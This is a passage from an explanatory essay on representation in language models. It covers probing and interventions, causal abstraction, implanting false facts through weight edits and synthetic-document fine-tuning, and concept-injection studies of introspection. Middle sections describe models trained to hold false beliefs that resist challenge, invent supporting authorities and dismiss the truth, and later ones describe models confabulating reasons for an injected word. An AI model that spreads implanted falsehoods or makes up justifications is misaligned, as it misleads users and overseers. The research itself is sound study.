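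Hao and Linzen checked for side effects by making the same kind of change to the activations for words that are neither nouns nor verbs. This did not harm BERT's predictions of those words, whereas changes along eight random directions increased its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by a factor of 52.8 on average. However, their main results used α = 5, which reverses the sign of each score and quadruples its size, and such activations may never occur in normal use. The sentences also followed a fixed pattern, and Hao and Linzen accept that other factors may influence verbs in ordinary text.

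### When the model picks the wrong verb

Suppose a model completes the sentence about the cat near the boats with "are". Its state may have carried the wrong number for the cat, no information about number, or the right number, which later layers failed to use. Only the first would be a misrepresentation. To test for it, researchers can check whether a probe classifies the cat as plural, and then whether shifting the state towards singular makes the model choose "is".

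Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, carried out both steps on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Their probes of the upper layer's memory identified the right grammatical number 91% of the time in sentences where the network went on to prefer the right verb, but only 65% of the time where it preferred the wrong one. In the sentences that went wrong, accuracy after a misleading noun fell below the roughly 50% expected by chance, which suggests that the state often carried the wrong number. The probes already did worse at the subject itself, so the problem had started before the misleading noun.

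The researchers then paused the network after the subject, shifted its state slightly towards the correct number and let it continue. It then preferred the right verb in 85.4% of ordinary sentences, up from 78.1%, and in 75.6% of grammatical nonsense sentences, up from 70.7%. The test set contained 41 ordinary sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so the net gain was only three ordinary sentences and 18 nonsense ones. This fits the idea that misrepresentation caused some of the errors, but most of them remained, perhaps because the shift was small or because they had other causes.

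*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), a study of Basque, gives evidence of other causes. The network's state largely contained the information needed to choose the right word ending even when the network chose the wrong one, so those errors may have come from how the network used its state.

### A board that the model never saw

The board game Othello can be used to test whether a model tracks something its input only implies, unlike a subject's number, which is a feature of the sentence itself. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published a study in which they trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from about 20 million randomly generated games. It received no rules or picture of the board, but only about 0.01% of the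 moves it predicted were illegal.

The researchers trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about 20% of the time, while the best probes with an extra layer were wrong less than 2% of the time. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe classified a chosen disc as the opposite colour, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of mistaken moves fell from about 2.7 to about 0.1 after the change. This worked even for boards that could never arise in a real game, so the model could hardly have memorised the right answers.

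Later in 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained why the linear probes had done badly. The model encoded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Since the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" at one move and "theirs" at the next, so no single direction corresponds to *black*. Linear probes trained on "mine" and "theirs" worked well, and a simple change along the directions they found was enough to flip a disc. The first team's probes had recovered real information about the board, but their labels didn't match how the model encoded it.

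Work in 2024 made the model's map of the board look less systematic. Millière and Buckner report that the model seems to rely on many separate and sometimes conflicting local rules, which together usually give the right answer, rather than on one consistent method for working out the board. They also see no evidence that it looks ahead for a winning sequence of moves, although later studies found some lookahead in models trained on chess. The interventions still show that the model uses information about individual squares, even if it lacks a complete map of the board.

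### Matching a network to an algorithm

Changing one disc tests only one state, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a way to test a whole proposed explanation. A simpler description of a network is a causal abstraction of it if changes to the description correspond to changes in the network, and the results of those changes always correspond too.

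Their main example is a puzzle with two pairs of items. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm for it has three steps:

1. Set B₁ to 1 if the first pair matches, and otherwise to 0.
2. Set B₂ to 1 if the second pair matches, and otherwise to 0.
3. Answer yes if B₁ = B₂.

Suppose the input is two cats and two cups, so B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and the answer is yes. Researchers also run the network on two cats, a cup and a spoon, for which B₂ is 0. They copy the state that supposedly corresponds to B₂ from this second run into the first. With B₂ changed to 0, the algorithm would answer no. If the network also answers no, although its input is still two cats and two cups, that is evidence that the copied state does correspond to B₂. They repeat the test with many inputs and with B₁.

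In a network trained on this puzzle, no group of individual units corresponded to B₁ or B₂. Researchers found a match only after rotating the space of activations to look at combinations of units instead of single ones. This resembles Chalmers's requirement that a system running a program would make the right transitions even in circumstances that never arise. With a neural network, researchers can create many of those circumstances and check whether it makes the right transitions.

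If researchers may use any mapping they like between an algorithm and a network, they face the old problem that even a wall could count as running a word processor. Geiger and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Denis Sutter and others that, under modest assumptions and with no limits on the mapping, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. The required mappings are extremely complicated. Limiting the search to rotations and other linear mappings excludes many of them, but Geiger and colleagues do not think linearity is the right limit in every case. They prefer to ask whether the proposed algorithm predicts what the network will do with new inputs.

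In 2025, Jing Huang and colleagues obtained a strong result of this kind using only linear mappings. They located the states that correspond to the steps of an algorithm and used them to predict how well a model would do on altered versions of a task. One task was to say whether a price lies between two others, and an altered version might give the prices in Turkish lira. The states helped predict the model's behaviour in cases where other methods could fail. A mapping that merely fitted the original examples would have helped little with the prices in lira.

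This approach can also give a process's intermediate states their content. If the inputs stand for cups and the output for yes or no, the state that corresponds to B₂ plausibly means that the second pair matches. But Geiger and colleagues assume the contents of the inputs and outputs and leave open where those contents come from.

It is also hard to determine when a network's state is wrong. Suppose the network answers wrongly because it treats two slightly different cups as the same. Under the simple algorithm, its state misrepresents the cups. But a more complicated algorithm, in which B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches *or consists of these two cups*, would fit the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the state would be correct. This is the disjunction problem again, with the two cups in place of the fly and the pellet. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might prefer the simple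 algorithm because it predicts more, or because the larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it. These reasons are sensible, but they don't follow from the network's match with an algorithm.

### What the state ought to track

The experiments on verbs likewise depend on a standard that the researchers supplied. Giulianelli and colleagues corrected the network's state using labels that gave the right number, singular or plural, for each sentence. In "The scissors are on the table", said of one pair, *plural* is correct if the state is about grammar but wrong if it is about how many things are on the table. Reversing the state would make the model write "is" in either case, so the intervention doesn't show which reading is right. People also sometimes write "The keys to the cabinet is", so if the state's function is to track what people are likely to write, a model that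 copies this slip may not have made an error.

Harding deals with this by having the researcher choose a task in advance, so that a state represents something relative to that task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general. For instance, a state that helped a model choose both verbs and pronouns would represent number separately for each task. The paper also rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Millière and Buckner keep the test for error but give it a smaller role. In their view, it can support the claim that a state misrepresented something only after a theory of content, such as one based on selected function, has set the standard of correctness.

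In the four-unit network, flipping the last three units of the pattern p makes the network settle on −p, whether we read p as a picture or as a vet's notes. Nothing in the network makes either reading the right one, so the standard has to come from somewhere else.

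## Inserting a fact or a concept and asking for it back

When researchers reversed the grammatical number in BERT's activations, they altered a state that the model had computed from its input sentence. Other researchers insert something that the model didn't get from its input or its original training, such as a false fact about baking or the concept of bread, and then ask the model for it. Because they know what they inserted, they can check how far its influence extends.

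### Three ways to insert a fact

Suppose engineers want a model to answer that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The easiest way is to state the 450°F figure in the prompt. The weights stay the same, and the figure is available only while it is in the prompt.

Another way is to edit selected weights. Researchers treat part of a layer as an associative memory in which a pattern k, computed from the subject of a sentence, retrieves a pattern v that leads to the answer. If W is the layer's table of weights, then Wk = v. The simplest edit that makes k retrieve a new pattern v* is

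W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk),

where kᵀ is k written as a row. Take a toy layer with a single output and the weights W = (350, 100). The pattern k = (1, 0) retrieves 350. To make it retrieve 450, the edit adds 100 × (1, 0), which gives W′ = (450, 100). The pattern (0, 1) still retrieves 100, but (1, 1), which overlaps with k, now retrieves 550 instead of 450. Real layers store patterns and not temperatures, but edits to them can have similar side effects. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a more careful version of this method to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

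Engineers can also fine-tune the model on documents that take the false fact for granted. A language model writes these documents, often thousands of them, in the style of news articles, textbooks and so on. The fine-tuning changes many weights at once, like the training on sentences about Ollie's lighthouse, but the fact appears in far more contexts.

### Learning "A is B" but not "B is A"

Variety matters because a model may learn less from a sentence than the sentence implies. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented statements that named a person and then gave a description, such as the director of a certain film. The models could give the description when asked about the person, but did no better than chance at naming the person from the description. The researchers called this the reversal curse, and found the same weakness in GPT-4 without fine-tuning it.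 GPT-4 named celebrities' parents correctly 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

The training method helps explain this. Teaching a model to predict "a lighthouse near Bergen" after "Ollie lives in" makes that continuation more likely, but nothing in that step makes "Ollie" more likely after "The cat in the lighthouse near Bergen is called".

Later work showed that the failure depends on how the model receives the fact. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues greatly reduced it by also training models on text with the word order reversed but names kept intact. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported that models handled reversals much better when the statements were in the prompt, and that adding a statement's consequences to the training text also improved fine-tuned models. So the reversal curse doesn't show that networks are unable to represent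 a relation between two things, only that a correct answer to one question can be weak evidence that a model represents the relation, since it may only have learned to continue a phrase.

### How deep an inserted fact goes

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared the three methods by belief depth, their term for how closely an inserted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They inserted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they used a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, including background and likely consequences.

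For the first method, another model wrote 20 persuasive prompts, and the researchers used the most effective one. For the second, they broke the description into single claims and inserted these with AlphaEdit, an editing method designed to preserve the model's other knowledge. For the third, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, each beginning with a special tag, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to mention the inserted fact when answering unrelated questions.

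The researchers also tested whether the model used the fact in tasks where it mattered only indirectly. For the cake example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another model judged whether each answer fitted 450°F or 350°F better. Facts from prompts and from synthetic documents both influenced these answers. A model trained on a false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Edited models did badly on all of these tasks. An edit often changed the model's answers about one consequence of a fact but not its other answers.

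The robustness tests compared prompted models with fine-tuned ones. The researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should rely on common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while models trained on synthetic documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. More time to reason made little difference. One reasoning model trained on the false cake fact mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F.

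Such persistence isn't clearly a sign of belief. An interpretationist would also look for a readiness to give up false claims, and the tests don't show that the model would revise the fact for good reasons.

Finally, Slocum and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied them to the inserted facts. When a false fact had been inserted by prompting or by training on synthetic documents, the probes usually classified it as true and the fact it had replaced as false. In a stricter test, they inserted 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and trained probes to find any direction that separated the false facts from true statements. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training data. The table gives the results for synthetic documents.

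| Kind of false fact | Example | Behaviour under challenge | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually kept | Missed all of them |
| Event before then | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually kept | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Plausible technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually kept | Found them |
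| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often given up | Found them |

The results for the latest events are less impressive than they look, because even the unaltered model often gave answers that fitted the false versions. A probe's success also doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the strict probe partly relied on words that express surprise, which are more common in synthetic documents than in ordinary web pages.

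The model used the inserted false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. An interpretationist might say that the model half believes the law, or that whether it believes the law has no exact answer. On an inferential theory, the law has a role in some of the model's reasoning but lacks the connections that would make it conflict with everything else the model has learned about physics.

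Functional theories give a different reason for caution. The answer "450°F" is a success if the standard is matching the synthetic documents. It is an error about cakes only if the model's earlier training gave its general machinery for answering questions the function of getting facts about the world right. If it did, the inserted fact misrepresents baking from the start, as the inserted fear misrepresented a harmless box in the mouse experiments. Otherwise, even an inserted fact that passes all the tests might only be a well-connected pattern of text.

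Slocum and colleagues also found that training on paraphrases of a single description generalised less well than training on varied documents. A few hundred similar sentences about Ollie's lighthouse might therefore teach a model little more than the answer "near Bergen".

### A fact that stays in the prompt

Prompting seems to produce the shallowest result, because the model can treat the fact as something it has just read. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to change this. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked place before each document. Then they used the same place to insert facts that had not appeared in training.

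They counted an answer as a success only if it relied on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. When the original model went along with a fact in the prompt, it almost always said where the fact had come from, so it succeeded on only 9% of simple questions. After training on 100 facts, the success rate for new facts was 65%, and after 10,000 it was 86%. A model trained this way would mention the fact while debugging a program, invent authorities that supported it and dismiss the truth as out of date.

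The inserted facts were still less secure than facts inserted by separate fine-tuning, and the model more often abandoned them when a user objected. It also tended to cite the prompt for events after its training data ended. However, it kept most of its ability to distinguish real places and substances from invented ones, an ability that models fine-tuned on a single false fact had partly lost.

To look for hidden disagreement, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle layers into the words those activations make more likely. False facts brought up words such as "false" and "incorrect" in the original model, but in the trained model they did so no more than true facts did. This is some evidence that the model had learned more than to avoid naming its source. That evidence is especially important because the researchers also tried a further stage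 of training that directly rewarded answers for not naming the prompt, which they warn makes the success rate harder to trust.

In this experiment, the weights hold only a general way of treating statements in a certain place, and each new fact is only in the prompt. Yet the model uses the fact much as it uses knowledge in its weights. On a theory that ties content to use, it therefore matters little whether the fact is in the weights or the prompt. Such a theory also gives more credit to the model than to a laptop that stores the same sentence permanently but does less with it.

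### Extracting and injecting a concept

Both kinds of fine-tuning insert whole claims. Concept injection inserts something smaller, and does so while the model is running. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes a simple way to find the concept vector. To get one for bread, he recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for the same request with other words:

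v = a(bread) − average of a(other words).

He then added this vector to the activations h that the model computed from a different text:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. With just two activations, a(bread) might be (3, 1) and the average (1, 2), so v is (2, −1). If α is 2, an ordinary state of (0, 1) becomes (4, −1).

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, told Claude models that someone might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. He counted an answer as a success if it was coherent and said yes before naming the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" for no obvious reason could infer from its own words that something was wrong.

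Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect anything. Abstract words such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best. In one of the stranger failures, after an injection of "ocean", a model wrote that it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections often produced garbled text.

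The injected vectors did not increase the model's yes answers to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward saying yes probably does not explain its reports of detecting a concept. To test whether saying yes was only the easiest way to start talking about the concept, Lindsey invited Opus 4.1 to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just two of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept, so the explanation seems to matter a great deal.

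In another of Lindsey's experiments, a model read an unrelated sentence and was supposed to answer with the first word that came to mind. Lindsey wrote the answer "bread" for it and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident. But if he had added the vector for bread to its activations for the earlier sentence, it was more likely to say it had meant the word and to make up a reason. Adding the vector only after the answer had no such effect. The model's response to the question therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the words of the conversation. The best layer for this effect differed from the best layer for detecting an injected thought, so the two results probably depend on different mechanisms.

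### Removing the vector before asking

In Lindsey's main experiment, the vector stayed in place while the model answered, so it could influence the words directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) instead injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a fixed first exchange, then switched the injection off before asking the model about it. A transformer saves some results for each token it processes so that later tokens can use them. The visible text was identical with or without the injection, so any difference in the answers had to come from these saved results.

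With an accurate description of the experiment, the probability of "yes" hardly changed, going from 0.2% without an injection to 0.3% with one. When the researchers added a document that explained how a model could use its earlier states and summarized Lindsey's findings, the probability went from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one.

To check for a general bias, they asked other questions after the same injections. Answers to obvious questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment, changed by less than 0.2 percentage points under this description of the experiment. Answers to questions that tend to cause mistakes, such as whether snakes have eyelids, changed by as much as 25.8 points, and under some prompts they changed more than answers to the question about the injection. Some of the effect could therefore come from the injection making the model less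 certain. But random noise of the same size as a concept vector raised the probability of "yes" by only 0.24 points, averaged over 16 prompts, while concept vectors raised it by 21.1.

The researchers also tested whether the saved results showed which of nine concepts they had injected. They gave the model a numbered list, changed the order from trial to trial and asked for a number, so a tendency to write "truth" would not produce the right answer. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits of information. With the best prompt, the researchers recovered 1.66 bits at layer 62 of 64, using a technique that shows what the model would answer if it skipped the remaining layers. At that layer, the model identified programming 99.9% of the time, death 89% and truth 86%, but never cats or bread. The signal was weaker in the final output.

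The prompt that produced these figures asked in poetic language whether anything was echoing, and included a passage on the history of introspection in psychology. Under the prompt that gave 39.9%, the researchers recovered only 1.05 bits, and the rate for death fell to about 6%. The other prompts gave odd results too. The model answered a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient most accurately when the prompt included a page of meaningless Latin. It was then right 84% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Telling it falsely that someone had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. The passage on introspection *reduced* Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the model then said yes in 97% of trials without an injection.

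When the researchers left the cat vector switched on, the model started talking about cats without being asked to, so the failure with cats doesn't mean that the vector was faulty. A state can push a model's writing towards cats even if the model can't pick cats from a list afterwards. If representing cats required the ability to report the state, this state would have no content. But we accept that a frog's detector and a person's early visual system represent things without requiring the frog or the person to be able to report those states.

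### Naming a concept and detecting an injection

Lindsey required a model both to detect an injection and to name the concept, but naming may require only a read-out of the injected vector, without any recognition that the vector is there. A vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model that has begun a sentence about its thoughts may simply complete it with that word.

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), researchers injected the concept of lightning into two models and wrote most of each model's answer, stopping just before the word that would name the thought. "Lightning" was then the most likely next word in both models. Without the injection, it ranked 18,967th in one and 25,338th in the other. Across all the concepts tested, the injected word ranked first in 49 of 101 cases for Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 for Nemotron. But the researchers had already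 written the claim to have detected something, so neither model had to detect anything.

Saying "yes" requires more, because a vector for bread has no obvious connection with that word. Some part of the model must respond to the mismatch between its activations and the context, but it could do this without any access to what the vector means.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found evidence for such an alarm. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials. When it named a specific wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 3,542 times out of 4,733, and its other wrong answers also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If it had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect more of its wrong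 answers to be related to that concept. Putting the right word into one of the model's earlier replies also improved its naming of the concept much more than its detection of the injection.

Their controls show that a yes can easily mislead. For many injection layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even in a layer where the two rates differed, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time at one injection strength. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than that, so the false claims don't account for the whole result.

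*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Lindsey and others, 2026), a study of Gemma 3 27B, describes "gate" features that make the model answer no by default. Many weaker features in earlier layers respond to different unusual patterns and together suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer yes. When the researchers returned the gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The rate at which the model named the concept after the researchers had supplied a yes fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports the idea that detecting and naming depend largely on different mechanisms.

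Training affects the first of these mechanisms. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma output "yes" in about 40% of trials both with and without an injection. Another model, OLMo, first detected injections reliably when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Nobody had trained either model to detect injections, so the mechanism must have developed for some other reason. Lindsey suggests it might be a general check for activations that don't fit their context.

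If so, it may not distinguish between a change to the activations and an odd input. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) tested this and found that models couldn't reliably tell injections from matching changes to the text they read. Similarly, a person who feels dizzy may know that something is wrong without knowing whether the room or her inner ear is the cause. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their own results don't show that the model monitors its states in any richer sense. The injected state might simply persist until a later part of the model reads it.

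Lindsey's original results concern Claude models released in 2024 and 2025. Much of the later evidence comes from open models, whose activations anyone can alter, and it is mixed. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small models injections also made "yes" more likely for unrelated questions, and that this bias explained the entire apparent effect. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested six models that also process images. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random ones, and never reported an injection when there was none. It named the concept only 3.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% when the researchers injected the vector without asking about thoughts.

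Experiments that don't inject anything also give conflicting results. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first model had some information the records lacked. In another, models' judgements about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

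### What the injected vector is about

The vector for bread is a difference in the activations that the model itself produced in response to the word "bread", and the researchers only copied it into a new setting. Injection therefore moves a possible representation without creating one. If the vector is about bread, it was about bread before anyone extracted it, because of how training had shaped the model.

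Random noise has no such history, and its effects are much weaker. Lindsey had to make random vectors much stronger than concept vectors before Opus 4.1 detected any, and even then it detected only nine in 100. This shows that models are sensitive to directions they already use, but not that those directions have content. When Lindsey reversed concept vectors, the model detected them about as well as the originals at a suitable strength. Nobody knows what, if anything, a reversed vector for bread would mean, and the words the model gave for reversed vectors followed no clear pattern.

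Better evidence would come from cases where a model's activations move towards a vector that nobody has injected. Lindsey also asked models to think about aquariums while copying out a sentence. Their activations moved towards the vector for aquariums, and more so than when he told them *not* to think about aquariums. The sentence was unrelated to aquariums, so this shift wasn't just a response to the words the model was writing. But the instruction had mentioned aquariums, and the model may only have kept that word active.

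It is also unclear exactly what the vector stands for. Lindsey recorded the activations for bread when the model was about to talk about it, so the vector could mean *bread*, the word "bread", or something like *bread is the next topic*. The last reading fits the experiment with the prefilled answer particularly well, since the model treated the injected state as a sign that it had been about to say "bread". That reading gives less support to the view that the state represents bread itself.

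On functional theories, the correct one of these readings is the one that explains why training preserved the state. If the state helped only by marking the topic of a conversation, injecting it misrepresents the conversation. If it helped by carrying information about bread itself, there is a case for the larger claim, but testing whether the model detects the vector can't establish this.

On a structural or inferential theory, the vector's connections matter more than the report. After an injection of "constellations", Opus 4.1 mentioned Orion and the Big Dipper, so the vector did more than trigger a single word. Lindsey warns, though, that such details may be made up. A better test would be to inject a concept, set a task that never asks for its name, such as choosing a shop or a tool, and see whether the concept changes the choice in a sensible way. For an interpretationist, the existing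 reports add only a little to the behaviour that needs explaining.

The claim to have detected a thought about bread is a claim about the model rather than about bread. A system could have states about bread without having states about those states. Evidence that a model can report its states would therefore show an additional ability, which a theory of content doesn't normally require. Lindsey says his experiments give only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state in this way.

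None of the experiments tests for experience, which a defender of phenomenal intentionality would look for. Some of the Claude models' answers described emotional reactions to the injected vector, but Lindsey did not design the experiment to check such descriptions. The detection rate also depends heavily on how developers trained a model to answer. In Gemma, suppressing the direction associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%.
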